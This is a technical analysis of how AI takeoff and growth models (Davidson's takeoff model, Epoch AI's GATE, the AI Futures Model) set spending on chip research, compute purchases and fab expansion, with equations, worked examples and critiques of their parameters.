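Apart from the ceiling, this is GATE's equation with λ = 1 and φ = 0.19. A sudden doubling of the research budget would double the growth rate of *H*, whereas in GATE it would raise growth by only about a tenth. The full takeoff model reduces this effect by assuming that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson's rough best guess for λ is two-thirds, so doubling the budget raises growth by about 59 percent. Chips therefore respond much more strongly to research spending in the takeoff model than in GATE, but the takeoff model's spending rule never raises that spending suddenly.

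### Why faster spending takes years to matter

At wake-up, the yearly research budget starts growing faster, but decades of earlier spending still make up most of the cumulative total. Suppose the budget has long grown by 5 percent a year. Cumulative spending then equals 20 times the current yearly budget. If the budget switches to 17 percent growth, cumulative spending after *t* years grows at the rate

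$$\frac{e^{0.17t}}{20 + (e^{0.17t}-1)/0.17}$$

The top is the yearly budget and the bottom is the cumulative total, both measured in multiples of the budget at wake-up. Starting from 100 billion dollars, and leaving out AI labor and the physical limit, this gives:

| Years after wake-up | Yearly research budget | Growth of cumulative research | Time for price-performance to double |
|---|---|---|---|
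| 0 | $100 billion | 5.0% | 2.7 years |
| 5 | $234 billion | 8.4% | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $547 billion | 11.8% | 1.1 years |
| 15 | $1.28 trillion | 14.3% | 0.9 years |

Cumulative growth passes 10 percent after a little over seven years, though Davidson gives about eight. If the budget had been growing by 4 percent beforehand, it would take nine years. Duplicated work lengthens the delay, so with λ at two-thirds, the equivalent point comes after almost 11 years.

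Five years after wake-up, chips are only about 1.5 times as good as they would have been if research had kept growing by 5 percent, but after ten years they are nearly six times as good. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI takes about five years to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Much of the benefit of the larger research budget may therefore arrive too late to affect this period. That may be why growth in hardware research spending is not among the seven parameters he lists as most important for the speed of the transition.

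The delay depends heavily on modeling wake-up as faster growth rather than a jump. If the yearly budget doubled overnight, cumulative spending would immediately start growing by 10 percent a year instead of 5. *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that leaving out such a jump may make the forecast too slow, but Davidson doubted that the field could absorb so much money productively.

### How long the budget takes to reach its cap

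A research budget of 100 billion dollars must grow elevenfold to reach 1 percent of today's GWP. At 17 percent a year, this takes

$$\frac{\ln 11}{0.17} \approx 14 \text{ years}$$

If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year, the cap rises with it, and the budget takes about 17 years to reach the cap. With the cap at 3 percent of gross world product, it takes 25 years. A five-year transition that began soon after wake-up would therefore end well before the budget reached its cap.

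The starting figure also affects how long research spending takes to reach a given level. The model counts about 80 billion dollars of semiconductor research in 2022. Davidson notes that one could instead count all research on computing and electronics, about 400 billion dollars, because chips eventually depend on progress in these wider fields. That budget would reach 1 percent of today's GWP in about six years. One could also count only research on AI chips, which he put at perhaps a few billion dollars. A budget of 4 billion dollars would take 33 years to reach the same level.

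All of these times refer to real research inputs. If researchers' salaries doubled while their number stayed the same, Davidson would count no growth, so spending could rise much faster than 17 percent a year. If a tenfold budget buys only 2.2 times as much research labor, as GATE assumes, spending would have to rise by about 49 percent a year to increase real inputs by 17 percent. At that rate, a budget of 100 billion dollars would pass a trillion in about five years.

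### The ratio of research to chips is a by-product

In the model, the ratio of research spending to chip purchases follows from two growth rates that Davidson estimated separately. If the world spends $100 billion on hardware research and $200 billion on computing at wake-up, it spends 50 cents on research for every dollar of computing. Research spending then grows by 17 percent a year and compute spending by 22 percent, so the ratio falls by about 5 percent a year. After ten years, the world spends $547 billion on research and $1.8 trillion on computing, or 30 cents per dollar. If both budgets reach their caps, the ratio is 10 cents per dollar.

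An economic boom lowers the ratio further. Of the 22 percent annual growth in compute spending, 3 percentage points come from normal economic growth and 19 from computing's rising share of the economy. If AI pushes economic growth up to 12 percent, compute spending grows by 31 percent. Under the model's rule, human labor in hardware research still grows by 17 percent, although research equipment grows somewhat faster. Research labor would then halve relative to compute spending about every five years.

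A buyer who expected this much growth in compute spending would spend far more on research at the start. With GATE's research parameters and an interest rate of 8 percent, the balance rule supports a research budget of about 3.6 times compute spending at wake-up. The takeoff model starts with a small research budget and raises it gradually, and buyers purchase much of the compute before the added research can make it cheaper.

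Davidson made one such comparison in a footnote to *Takeoff speeds report*. He argued that a developer about to spend a trillion dollars on a training run should be willing to spend 500 billion on research that doubles price-performance. By his estimate of returns, one doubling requires about 14 percent more cumulative research. If cumulative research stands at 2 trillion dollars, the doubling would cost about 285 billion, which is less than the 500 billion, provided that the extra researchers do not duplicate each other's work. He used the example to argue that demand for research would be high. The simulation does not include this calculation, so a planned trillion-dollar training run does not raise the research budget.

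To test uncertainty, Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters and assumed a strong correlation between investment growth in different areas. A simulation with rapid growth in chip production therefore usually has rapid growth in research. This is a plausible assumption about investors' enthusiasm, but it means that fewer simulations combine heavy investment in chips with little investment in research, or the reverse.

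### AI researchers add to the work but not to the budget

As AI improves, it takes over part of the work of designing chips. *Takeoff speeds report* describes this with a simplified equation for real inputs to hardware research:

$$\text{research input} = K^{0.3} \, L^{0.7(1-f)} \, C^{0.7f}$$

Here *K* is research equipment, *L* is human labor, *C* is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and *f* is the fraction of cognitive research tasks that AI has automated. Equipment's share of the input stays at 30 percent because some experiments need physical tests. As *f* rises, AI takes over more of the remaining 70 percent.

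Suppose AI has automated a quarter of these tasks, the effective compute devoted to them doubles or more each year (a continuous rate of 100 percent), and human labor and equipment grow by 17 percent. Research input then grows by

$$\underbrace{0.3 \times 17\%}_{\text{equipment}} + \underbrace{0.7 \times 0.75 \times 17\%}_{\text{people}} + \underbrace{0.7 \times 0.25 \times 100\%}_{\text{AI}} \approx 31.5\%$$

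AI contributes more than half of this growth, while the budget for people and equipment still grows by 17 percent. In the full model, AI contributes somewhat less at this stage because the tasks that people still do hold back the rest. Equipment also limits progress. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no additional equipment would speed up hardware progress about a hundredfold.

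The research budget doesn't include the cost of running these AI researchers. They run on a share of the world's effective compute. That share also follows a preset rule and rises quickly after wake-up.

Most of the acceleration in chip progress probably comes from AI labor. In the median simulation results, price-performance doubles every 3.1 years a decade before full automation, every 2.7 years with five years left, every 1.2 years with two years left, and every 0.3 years in the final year. Human spending alone could not produce this change, because even permanent growth of 17 percent in cumulative research, with no decline in returns, would only cut the doubling time to about 0.8 years.

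### Investment without profit

Davidson lists as a limitation that the model ignores the incentives to invest in training runs and research, and instead makes "hacky assumptions" about spending before and after wake-up. When a reader asked about profits, he called this a significant weakness. He said AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs much above, say, $5 billion, even after many investors had recognized AI's potential. The transition would then be slower than the model predicts. He also said Epoch AI was working on a model in which investors maximize future profits. GATE, which appeared two years later, maximizes welfare instead.

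A related problem is that the wake-up trigger depends on what AI could do, not on what anyone earns from it. The model also assumes that companies put AI to work as soon as it is capable enough. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft asked for the model to include adoption delays explicitly. If companies take several years to adopt AI, investors may see little revenue at the 6 percent mark and hold back. They may also invest much earlier if they see impressive demonstrations. Davidson considered reinvested revenue and outside investment as possible sources of money, but modeled neither in detail.

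The date of wake-up has a moderate effect through hardware research. If wake-up comes five years earlier, chips ten years after that earlier date are about 3.8 times as good as they would otherwise have been, by the same calculation as in the table above. This is slightly more than a year of progress at the average pace Davidson calculates for human investment alone. The total effect on forecasts is larger because wake-up also speeds up chip production, software research and the growth of the largest training run.

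The same reviewer also had a broader concern that the model's equations might have entirely the wrong form. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft, and suggested starting the model in 2012 to check how well it predicts the following decade. This test would be useful but would provide little evidence about the wake-up rule, since the model's wake-up had not happened by 2022.

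In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of GATE, Ryan Greenblatt judged that GATE better captures how AI earns money and how investors use that money to build more fabs. This helps when asking how spending would respond to AI's success. It matters less when money is not the main constraint, and Davidson thought money would not be the main constraint after wake-up.

He justifies the rules by pointing to limits on supply. *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a buyer could not have spent 100 billion dollars on AI chips in 2022, because Nvidia's data center business sold only about 10 billion dollars' worth that year. The buyer would also have struggled to find enough qualified researchers. If investors want as many chips and researchers as they can get, the supply of both grows as fast as factories and training programs allow. A modeler can then estimate those growth rates from past expansions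 without calculating the return on either.

This argument is strongest in the first years after wake-up. It is weaker where chips and research compete for the same engineers, equipment or public money, since faster growth in one then slows the other. It also does not explain the caps, which are based on guesses about how much the world would be willing to spend. Davidson also accepts that higher pay would draw some more people into the field, so even the limits on supply depend partly on what investors expect to gain.

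Preset rules are also easy to inspect. A reader who thinks 17 percent is too low can see which precedents it came from and try another number in the online version that Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced. An optimized budget is harder to trace because it depends on the planner's expectations about every later year.

### Fixed shares in the AI Futures Model

Modelers have continued to use preset rules since GATE appeared. The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which focuses on how AI speeds up software research, takes the growth of AI companies' computing power as an input, so it doesn't model decisions about chip research or chip factories. It also relies on assumptions about how companies divide that computing power among training new systems, running experiments and operating AI systems that do research, which is the same allocation problem on a smaller scale.

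One of the model's developers said the team had not had time to work out the best division and expected it to matter less than other parts of the model. It was also unclear what "best" should mean. A company that wants the most capable system by the end of the year should use all its computing power for experiments at first, then switch entirely to training. Real companies do not work to a single deadline, and a more realistic goal would make the equations harder to solve.

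The developer proposed checking how many chips the company must add to its experiments to keep software progress at the same speed if it takes one chip away from the AI systems doing research. If the company has divided its chips well between these two uses, the answer is always one, since otherwise it could speed up progress by moving chips from one use to the other. The developer had not yet run this check on the model but bet that the answer would differ from one.

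## Spending chosen by optimization: how GATE sets the shares

GATE's planner sets every budget by the test the AI Futures developer proposed for chips. For example, it moves dollars from chip purchases to chip research as long as each move raises welfare. Comparing the two uses requires following each dollar to the consumption it eventually makes possible.

### What the planner chooses

In each simulated year, the planner divides output among consumption and the four kinds of investment, within the budget set out earlier, and divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them:

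$$D + \int_0^1 C_i \, di \le C$$

*D* is the effective compute used for training, and *C_i* is the effective compute used to run AI systems on task *i*. GATE orders tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest). The planner also assigns workers to tasks. By default, workers can move freely, so the best choice is to spread them evenly over the tasks that AI cannot yet do.

Within these limits, the planner maximizes the discounted welfare of an average household, with a discount rate β of 5 percent and an η of 1.45. Because the default model contains no risk, η, which *GATE* calls relative risk aversion, only determines how readily the planner gives up consumption now for more later. Epoch AI started from a meta-analysis whose average for the United States corresponds to an η of about 1.7. It chose a lower value because people in richer countries seem more willing to postpone consumption,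 and GATE's population becomes rich quickly. The lower value favors investment by reducing the planner's interest rate, from about 25 to 22 percent if consumption per person grows by 12 percent a year.

### From a dollar to output

A dollar spent on chips adds computing power directly: 10¹⁸ FLOP a year at the starting price-performance, or less if the planner is expanding the chip stock quickly. The planner can use this computing power to run more copies of existing AI systems or to train better ones.

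Running more copies of an AI adds digital workers to tasks that AI can already do. A digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year on the easiest task and 10²⁴ on the hardest. A dollar of chips can run a thousand workers on the easiest task, but one worker on the hardest task needs a million dollars' worth of chips. Extra workers on automated tasks soon add little, because the remaining tasks limit production.

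In GATE, training can increase the share of tasks that AI can do. The model measures capability by the effective compute in the largest training run, multiplied by about 316 because systems can make up for some missing training by computing longer on each task. At the default settings, this measure starts at about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, when AI can do 10 percent of tasks. That share doesn't grow until the measure reaches roughly 10^30.6 FLOP. From there, each tenfold increase lets AI do another 15 percent of all tasks, until it can do all of them at 10^36.5 FLOP.

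The planner therefore has to raise capability more than 200-fold before training automates any new tasks. An investor who judged training by its recent results would see no new automation during this period, but GATE's planner funds it anyway because it takes later gains into account. Going from 10 to 50 percent automation would multiply output by about 2.6 if digital workers were plentiful, displaced people moved to other tasks, and the stock of ordinary capital stayed the same.

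A dollar of hardware research adds computing power only by improving the chips that the planner then buys. Added to a research budget of 100 billion dollars, it raises *H* by about 385,000 FLOP per year per dollar, a tiny fraction of the starting value of 10¹⁸. On chip purchases of 200 billion dollars, the gain is 7.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a year, one-thirteenth of what the dollar would have added if spent directly on chips. The research also improves the chips bought in every later year, although its effect gradually fades. If purchases reached 2.6 trillion dollars a year, the gain from one year's purchases would equal that from spending the dollar directly on chips.

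Cheaper computing matters most for the hardest tasks. Few digital workers would produce enough to justify $1 million of chips each. If *H* and software efficiency both rose tenfold, the same worker would need only $10,000 of chips.

### Why the last dollars are worth the same

If the last dollar of research added more to welfare than the last dollar of chips, the planner could do better by moving money from chips to research. At the best plan, the last dollar in each use must therefore have the same value, including the last dollar of consumption. For hardware research and chips, this means

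$$u'(c) = v_H \, \frac{\partial \dot H}{\partial I_H} = v_Q \, \frac{\partial \dot Q}{\partial I_Q}$$

Here *u′(c)* is the value of a little more consumption, *Q* is the stock of physical computing power, and *v_H* and *v_Q* are the lifetime welfare gains from one more unit of *H* and *Q*. Software research and ordinary capital have matching terms. The equality holds for every use that receives money, but a use can receive nothing if its first dollar would be worth less than a dollar of consumption.

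*GATE* does not print these conditions, but they follow from the planner's problem. Combined with GATE's research equation, they give a compact rule:

$$I_H = \lambda \times \frac{v_H \dot H}{u'(c)}$$

The planner's hardware research budget is 14 percent of the dollar value of the year's improvement in chips. The balance rule is a special case in which the improvement is worth whatever it saves on later purchases. Since λ is also 0.14 for software, the planner divides research spending between hardware and software in proportion to the value of the year's progress in each.

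These values change from year to year, and the shares change with them. In the earlier example, compute spending grows by 20 percent a year for ten years and then levels off, with interest at 5 percent. At the start, the best research budget is about 1.6 times compute spending. Ten years later it is 0.4 times compute spending, because the growth is over. The research budget has risen by more than half in dollars, while compute spending has risen about 6.2-fold. A constant ratio of research to compute spending would give too little research at the start or too much at the end.

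Other changes shift spending in different directions. As chips approach their physical limits, research becomes less productive. Better software improves the existing stock of chips, so it matters more as the stock grows. Once AI can do every task, further training has no value in GATE, so the planner stops it. Epoch AI warns that the model probably predicts poorly near and after this point, since real AI systems might go on to do valuable things that people cannot.

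The planner never cuts hardware research to zero while cheaper chips still have some value. With λ at 0.14, a budget of 1 billion dollars would still produce about half as much progress as 100 billion, and an extra dollar would add about 52 times as much progress as it does at 100 billion. An industry that cut its research by 99 percent seems unlikely to keep improving chips half as fast, so the equation is probably unreliable for very small budgets.

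### What the model inherits and what the planner chooses

Epoch AI starts GATE with estimates for around the start of 2025. The planner takes the initial stocks, such as existing chips and knowledge, as given, but chooses the spending from scratch.

| Starting value | Default | Role in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary capital | 450 trillion dollars | inherited |
| Hardware price-performance | 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar | inherited |
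| Computing power for running AI | 10²⁸ FLOP a year | inherited |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | inherited |
| Compute spending | 200 billion dollars a year | planner can choose another figure |
| Hardware research | 100 billion dollars a year | fits the research equation; planner can choose another figure |
| Software research | 5 billion dollars a year | fits the research equation; planner can choose another figure |

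The compute spending figure comes from reports that major AI firms spent about 50 billion dollars a quarter in 2024. For hardware research, Epoch AI began with the 2022 research budgets of five chip companies, led by Intel with 17.5 billion dollars. It assumed that around 100 companies do significant chip research and that the second-largest spends half as much as Intel, the third-largest a third, and so on. This gives about 90 billion dollars, which Epoch AI rounded up to 100 billion. The five companies account for only about 37 billion, so most of the estimate depends on the assumed pattern.

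A higher figure would lead the planner to spend less on hardware research rather than more, because Epoch AI uses the figure to work out how much progress each research dollar buys. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware research and chips improved no faster than they do, each dollar would be less productive than GATE assumes. By the balance rule, the planner would then choose a budget about 31 percent smaller.

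GATE does not require spending in the first optimized year to be close to spending the year before. Expanding the chip stock quickly costs extra, but hardware research has no adjustment cost, so only the low λ discourages a sudden increase. The planner could raise the research budget tenfold at once, whereas the same increase would take more than 13 years under the takeoff model's post-wake-up rule.

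According to Epoch AI's documentation, investment near the start of a simulation can be quite different from today's. A large jump in the first year shows how far actual budgets are from those the planner would choose under the model's assumptions. It is poor evidence of how fast real companies would reach those budgets.

The starting values for computing power also fit together poorly. At the starting price-performance, $200 billion would buy 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year, 20 times the computing power the planner starts with. Epoch AI had divided its estimate of the existing stock by ten because developers probably couldn't use all of it for AI training. A planner with so few chips has another reason to spend heavily in the first years, although expanding such a small stock quickly is also expensive.

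### How the software finds a plan

GATE is too complex to solve with algebra, so Epoch AI's software searches for the best plan numerically. It works in yearly steps and typically produces an 80-year plan, but it maximizes welfare over about 160 years. Investment in the final year is worthless because the model counts no consumption after it, so a planner who looked only 80 years ahead would stop research and let the chip stock run down as the end approached. With the longer horizon, this distortion occurs long after the years that users see. By year 160, the discount rate has reduced the weight on people's well-being to about 0.05 percent of its initial level, and Epoch AI found that longer horizons made a negligible difference.

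The five output shares must add up to one, so the software can choose only four of them freely each year. It also chooses the split between training and running AI, which makes five choices a year, or 800 over 160 years. The software starts with a guess for all 800 numbers, simulates the economy, and calculates how a small change in each number would affect total welfare. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise welfare and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of steps. Developers also use this method, called gradient descent, to train AI systems.

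By default, the planner has perfect foresight, so it knows from the first year how much computing each task will require and how productive research will be decades later. An optional setting adds uncertainty about whether AI can automate every task. In an example from Epoch AI's documentation, investors initially see a 50 percent chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30 percent chance that it stops at 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it reaches 100 percent. Once AI has automated more than half of all tasks, they rule out the first possibility.

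The documentation then divides the freed 50 percent equally, giving chances of 55 and 45 percent. The formula in *GATE* keeps the remaining chances in proportion, which gives 60 and 40 percent. Under either version, doubt about automation should greatly reduce spending on hardware research, since much of that research's value comes from large later purchases that are worthwhile only if automation continues. Even with this setting on, the model assumes no uncertainty about how much each research dollar will improve chips.

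### What can go wrong in the search

Gradient descent can get stuck at a plan that beats all similar plans but is worse than a very different one. The published appendix of *GATE* still contains an editorial note suggesting a description of any steps taken to avoid this problem. Elsewhere, the paper describes two checks, one of which is to solve a much simpler version of the problem, in which the planner keeps a single set of shares throughout each phase of automation. If the simpler plan achieves higher welfare, the full search has failed to find the best plan.

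The other check deals with very high consumption. At the default η, people who become a thousand times richer already have about 96 percent of the well-being they could ever gain from consumption. Further increases barely change total welfare, so the search has little to guide it. The software therefore solves the problem again with a welfare function that levels off more slowly, then tests whether the new plan scores higher on the original function.

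*GATE* advises particular caution with three settings: how easily one task can substitute for another, the range of computing power over which automation happens, and η. Epoch AI recommends that users change a parameter slightly as a test. This can catch an unstable search, but not one that reliably ends at the same wrong plan.

The search could also get the research budget wrong without making the overall plan noticeably worse. In the earlier example, with a flat compute bill of 200 billion dollars and 5 percent interest, the best research budget is about 80 billion. Doubling that budget for one year would cost the economy about 21 billion dollars in total, and halving it would cost about 13 billion. Either loss is less than 0.02 percent of a year's world output, so a search that stops when improvements become small could miss the best budget by a factor of two. GATE's growth path would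 hardly change, but anyone using the model to decide how much to spend on chip research would get a very different answer.

### When a market would choose the same plan

In a competitive market, companies buy chips until the last dollar spent earns just enough to cover interest, wear and the fall in chip prices. Households save until the interest they earn makes up for waiting to spend. The planner makes the same comparisons. The market outcome matches the planner's plan if people can trade everything that matters to them, nobody has market power, and all costs and benefits fall on those who cause them.

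Research violates the last condition because other companies share the benefits of cheaper chips. In his review for Epoch AI, Golub suggests that good enough markets for intellectual property could restore the match, since researchers would then be paid by everyone who used their discoveries. He also recommended adding taxes and subsidies to the model. A subsidy could move private research spending towards the planner's level, and GATE could then estimate how much sooner automation would happen.

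Training creates a similar problem because, as *GATE* points out, developers can copy a trained model any number of times without training it again. If competition pushed the price of AI services down to the cost of running them, developers could not recover the cost of training. In practice, developers charge more than that, and several train similar models separately. GATE has one continuous training run that serves the whole economy, so it avoids both the markup and the duplication.

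When *GATE*'s R&D wedge, ξ, is at its default value of 8, the planner acts as if only an eighth of the research budget had any effect. Because λ is low, dividing the budget by 8 reduces the resulting growth in *H* by only 25 percent (8^−0.14 is about 0.75). By the balance rule, the planner would cut hardware research by about 29 percent, compared with about 91 percent for a company that received only an eighth of the benefits.

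The printed formula in *GATE* for the effect of an extra research dollar omits a factor of 1/ξ. Without that factor, a wedge of 8 would make extra research look about six times *more* productive. According to the paper, the software plans using the understated returns and then simulates the economy with the true ones, but according to the documentation, the wedge lowers the true returns as well. Anyone who uses the wedge to imitate private companies should check that research spending falls as much as intended.

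The same wedge applies to hardware and software research. It can make both less attractive than buying chips, but it cannot represent a case where chipmakers profit from patents on their discoveries while software ideas spread freely.

### Chip research in other recent models

Like the AI Futures Model, several other recent models have no chip research budget to optimize. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists separate research sectors for software, hardware and data among its possible extensions. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI systems that improve AI software could keep accelerating progress, and finds that they could produce dramatically better systems within months even with fixed computing power. A model of that question can reasonably leave out chip research, since new chips would take longer to design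 and manufacture.

A model with several research sectors could include chips more naturally. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years.

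The main result of this work is a condition for explosive growth, whereas GATE's optimization gives a recommended budget for each use. Links between sectors would also affect that budget. In GATE, better chips help other research only indirectly, by making the economy richer. If better chips also made software research more productive, as Davidson and colleagues allow, a planner would have another reason to fund chip research.

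## How the models represent chip factories

GATE and the takeoff model have no separate budget for chip factories, so neither can be used to compare spending a dollar on a new fab with spending it on research or chips. GATE includes fabs in compute hardware and makes computing power more expensive when the planner adds it quickly. The takeoff model limits how fast chip production can grow and imposes a delay before new designs go on sale. GATE's planner can therefore get almost any number of chips this year by paying enough, whereas in the takeoff model no amount of money makes production grow faster than the preset limit.

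### The price of expanding quickly in GATE

*GATE* gives the cost of adding computing power as

$$I_Q = \frac{Q}{\chi\, a_Q H}\left[\left(1 + a_Q\,\frac{I_q H}{Q}\right)^{\chi} - 1\right]$$

Here *I_q* is what the new chips would cost at list price, meaning the price that *H* implies, and *I_Q* is what the planner actually pays. *Q* is the existing stock of computing power, so *I_q H*/*Q* is the amount added in a year as a share of the stock. The timescale *a_Q* is 2 years by default, and the exponent χ is 4. These values give the following prices:

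| Computing power added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average price, as a multiple of list price | Price of the last unit, as a multiple of list price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

These additions include replacements for the 30 percent of chips that wear out each year, so a planner who adds 30 percent only keeps the stock constant and still pays 2.3 times list price. Expanding ordinary capital is much cheaper. Its exponent is 2 and its timescale is one year, so adding 30 percent costs 1.15 times list price and adding 100 percent costs 1.5 times.

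Because the formula is steep, the planner can save money by spreading purchases out. Doubling the stock in a single year costs ten times list price. Ignoring wear, adding the same amount in two equal yearly steps costs about 3.1 times list price, because each step is smaller relative to the stock.

Friction is especially high at GATE's starting values, because initial compute spending is 20 times what the initial stock would cost at list price. By the formula, that spending adds about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, so each unit of compute costs nearly 16 times its list price. If Epoch AI had not divided its estimate of the stock by ten, the same money would add about four times as much compute.

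### Evidence for the timescale and the exponent

Epoch AI based the timescale on how long fabs take to build. It cites VerWey's 2021 study of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which found that the time from construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region.

Other estimates are somewhat longer. MITRE's *Current- and Future-State Legacy Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity* (2024), a briefing on older types of chip, gives about 2.5 years from the start of construction to commercial production. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* reports that fabs in East Asia reach volume production in 28 to 32 months and that projects in the United States and Europe tend to take longer. These figures do not necessarily contradict VerWey's, because reaching volume production can take longer than starting production. With a timescale of 2.5 years, doubling the stock in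 a year would cost about 15 times list price instead of 10.

The evidence for the exponent is weaker. Epoch AI chose a higher exponent than for ordinary capital, reasoning that AI chips depend on specialized lithography machines, chemicals and advanced packaging (the assembly of chips into finished processors), all of which are hard to expand. It cites no measurement of how chip costs rise with the speed of expansion. *GATE* allows exponents from 3 to 5 and timescales from 1 to 4 years. Across those ranges, keeping the stock constant costs between 1.3 and 8.4 times list price.

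*GATE*'s descriptions of the timescale also make the friction hard to judge. It describes 1/*a_Q*, which is 50 percent a year by default, as the rate at which the stock can grow before adjustment costs become significant. But at that rate of addition, the average price is already almost four times list price. *GATE* also says that with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, a planner who spends as much as the whole stock is worth loses around 70 percent of the money. The formula gives a loss of 27 percent, so 70 percent is probably the share that is not lost. At the default settings, the loss is 63 percent.

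### Expansion leaves no factory behind

In the model, whatever the planner pays above list price adds nothing to future production capacity. In reality, much of the cost of a rapid expansion goes into factories that can keep making chips for years.

Suppose two economies have equal stocks of computing power. Last year, one made chips equal to half of today's stock and the other made only a tenth. If both add half of the stock next year, each pays 3.8 times list price in GATE. In reality, the first economy could repeat last year's output with the fabs it has, while the second would have to make five times as many chips as it did last year.

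In GATE, buying chips makes later additions cheaper because it enlarges the stock against which the formula measures growth. This advantage disappears as the chips wear out. If purchases stopped for two years, the stock would shrink by about 45 percent, and rebuilding it would cost as much as if the fabs that made those chips had never existed.

A region that keeps building fabs can also expect to build later ones faster, because its workers gain experience. McKinsey attributes some of the delays in the United States and Europe to a shortage of workers who have built fabs before, since neither region had built them on such a scale for decades. GATE's formula does not include this effect of experience on construction speed.

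### Better chips count as expansion

GATE's friction depends on growth in FLOP, not on the number of chips or wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. A chip that can perform twice as many FLOP therefore strains the model's production capacity as much as two ordinary chips. In a real chip factory, a better design can often use the same production line and the same number of wafers.

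An industry that sells the same number of chips every year while *H* grows by 27.5 percent a year never needs to expand its fabs. In GATE, however, the stock of computing power eventually grows by 27.5 percent a year, and replacing worn-out chips takes another 30 percent. Buyers therefore buy computing power equal to 57.5 percent of the stock each year and pay 4.4 times list price indefinitely. If chips stopped improving, they would pay 2.3 times list price.

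Under the formula, a 1 percent improvement in *H* also adds exactly as much computing power in a given year as a 1 percent larger compute budget. Starting from a constant stock, doubling either one increases the year's additions by only 44 percent. Friction thus reduces the immediate gains from better chips and from more spending by the same proportion.

So the balance rule still works in GATE, as long as the compute bill includes friction. For any planned path of computing power, chips that are 1 percent better lower the whole bill by about 1 percent.

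If friction depended on the number of chips, research would be worth more. With chips that were 1 percent better, buyers could meet the same target with 1 percent fewer chips and avoid buying the most expensive ones. In a market that buys just enough chips to replace worn-out ones, the bill would initially fall by about 1.8 percent. The extra saving would fade as the stock of chips shrank slightly. With a flat bill, the justified research budget would be about 10 percent larger at 5 percent interest and about 40 percent larger at 38 percent interest.

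GATE's treatment is more realistic for improvements that require a new manufacturing process than for improvements in design, because a new process requires chipmakers to buy new machines or build new fabs. In Cotra's sketch of future progress, designs suited to AI contribute more than better transistors, so much of the improvement might need little new fab capacity.

### Growth limits and delays in the takeoff model

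In *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the number of chips grows at a preset 22 percent a year after wake-up, however much the industry has invested in chip factories. None of the three core equations describes chipmaking.

*Takeoff speeds report* gives four kinds of evidence for this rate:

| Evidence | Yearly growth | Range Davidson drew from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% in 2012–2020, 18% in 2018–2020 | 5–20% |
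| TSMC's revenue | 14% in 2011–2021, 29% in 2019–2021 | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Number of fabs, if it doubles in the time needed to build one | 14–35% | 10–25% |

He considered the first row the least informative because demand after wake-up would be much higher, so he averaged only the midpoints of the other three ranges. He would be surprised by a rate below 10 percent or above 40 percent. At rates above 40 percent, production would double in less than 21 months.

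Each comparison has problems. As with research, a single company can grow by hiring from its rivals. Even so, TSMC's workforce grew by only 8 percent a year, and Davidson doubted that output could grow by 30 percent a year for very long without faster hiring. American munitions production grew by as much as 80 percent a year, but it started from a low base, and manufacturers could refit existing factories, which would not work for advanced chips. The last row assumes that the industry can build one new fab for every existing fab and staff them all, which Davidson called aggressive. He took its construction times of 2 to 5 years from a quick search. VerWey's shorter times would give growth of 32 to 43 percent a year.

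The takeoff model counts chips separately from their quality, so better chips do not use up production capacity. It also holds the price of a chip constant, so scarcity does not raise costs. If chip production grew by 22 percent a year and *H* by 27.5 percent, the same expansion would cost about seven times list price in GATE.

The model also delays the benefits of research. Davidson explains that chipmakers sometimes have to upgrade fabs or build new ones before they can produce the latest designs. By default, chips go on sale one year after researchers design them. The conservative setting is 2.5 years, roughly the time needed to build a fab, and the aggressive setting is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make immediately. The default is a compromise between the two. Spending more on fabs does not shorten the delay.

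A one-year delay means that the chips on sale are about 24 percent less efficient than the newest designs if designs improve by 27.5 percent a year, and they would be only one-eighth as efficient if designs doubled in efficiency every four months. New chips then take time to replace old ones. In one estimate, *Takeoff speeds report* assumes that the world's stock of chips equals about two years of production, so even a design that took over all production at once would make up only about half of the stock after a year.

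GATE has no such delay, so research immediately improves the chips on sale. If spending on compute stayed constant, adding a one-year delay to the balance rule would reduce the justified research budget by about 5 percent at 5 percent interest, but by about a third at 38 percent interest. A 2.5-year delay at 38 percent interest would reduce it by about 60 percent. GATE therefore overstates the value of research most when its economy is growing fastest.

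### Computing power is growing faster than fab capacity

The industry association SEMI (2025) expected the world's capacity to process standard 300-millimeter wafers to grow by 7 percent a year from the end of 2024 through 2028, reaching 11.1 million wafers a month. It expected capacity for advanced chips to grow by 69 percent over the same period, or about 14 percent a year. Both rates are below the takeoff model's 22 percent, although the model's rate assumes the all-out effort that follows wake-up.

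Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that the total computing capacity of installed AI chips is growing 2.3-fold a year, and projects that this will continue through higher production and better chips. Four years of such growth would multiply capacity by 28. Over the same period, *H* would triple at GATE's initial rate, and advanced fab capacity would grow 1.7-fold. If computing power per wafer rises as fast as *H*, these two changes together would increase capacity only about fivefold. The remaining factor of five or six would have to come mainly from shifting wafers from other products to AI chips.

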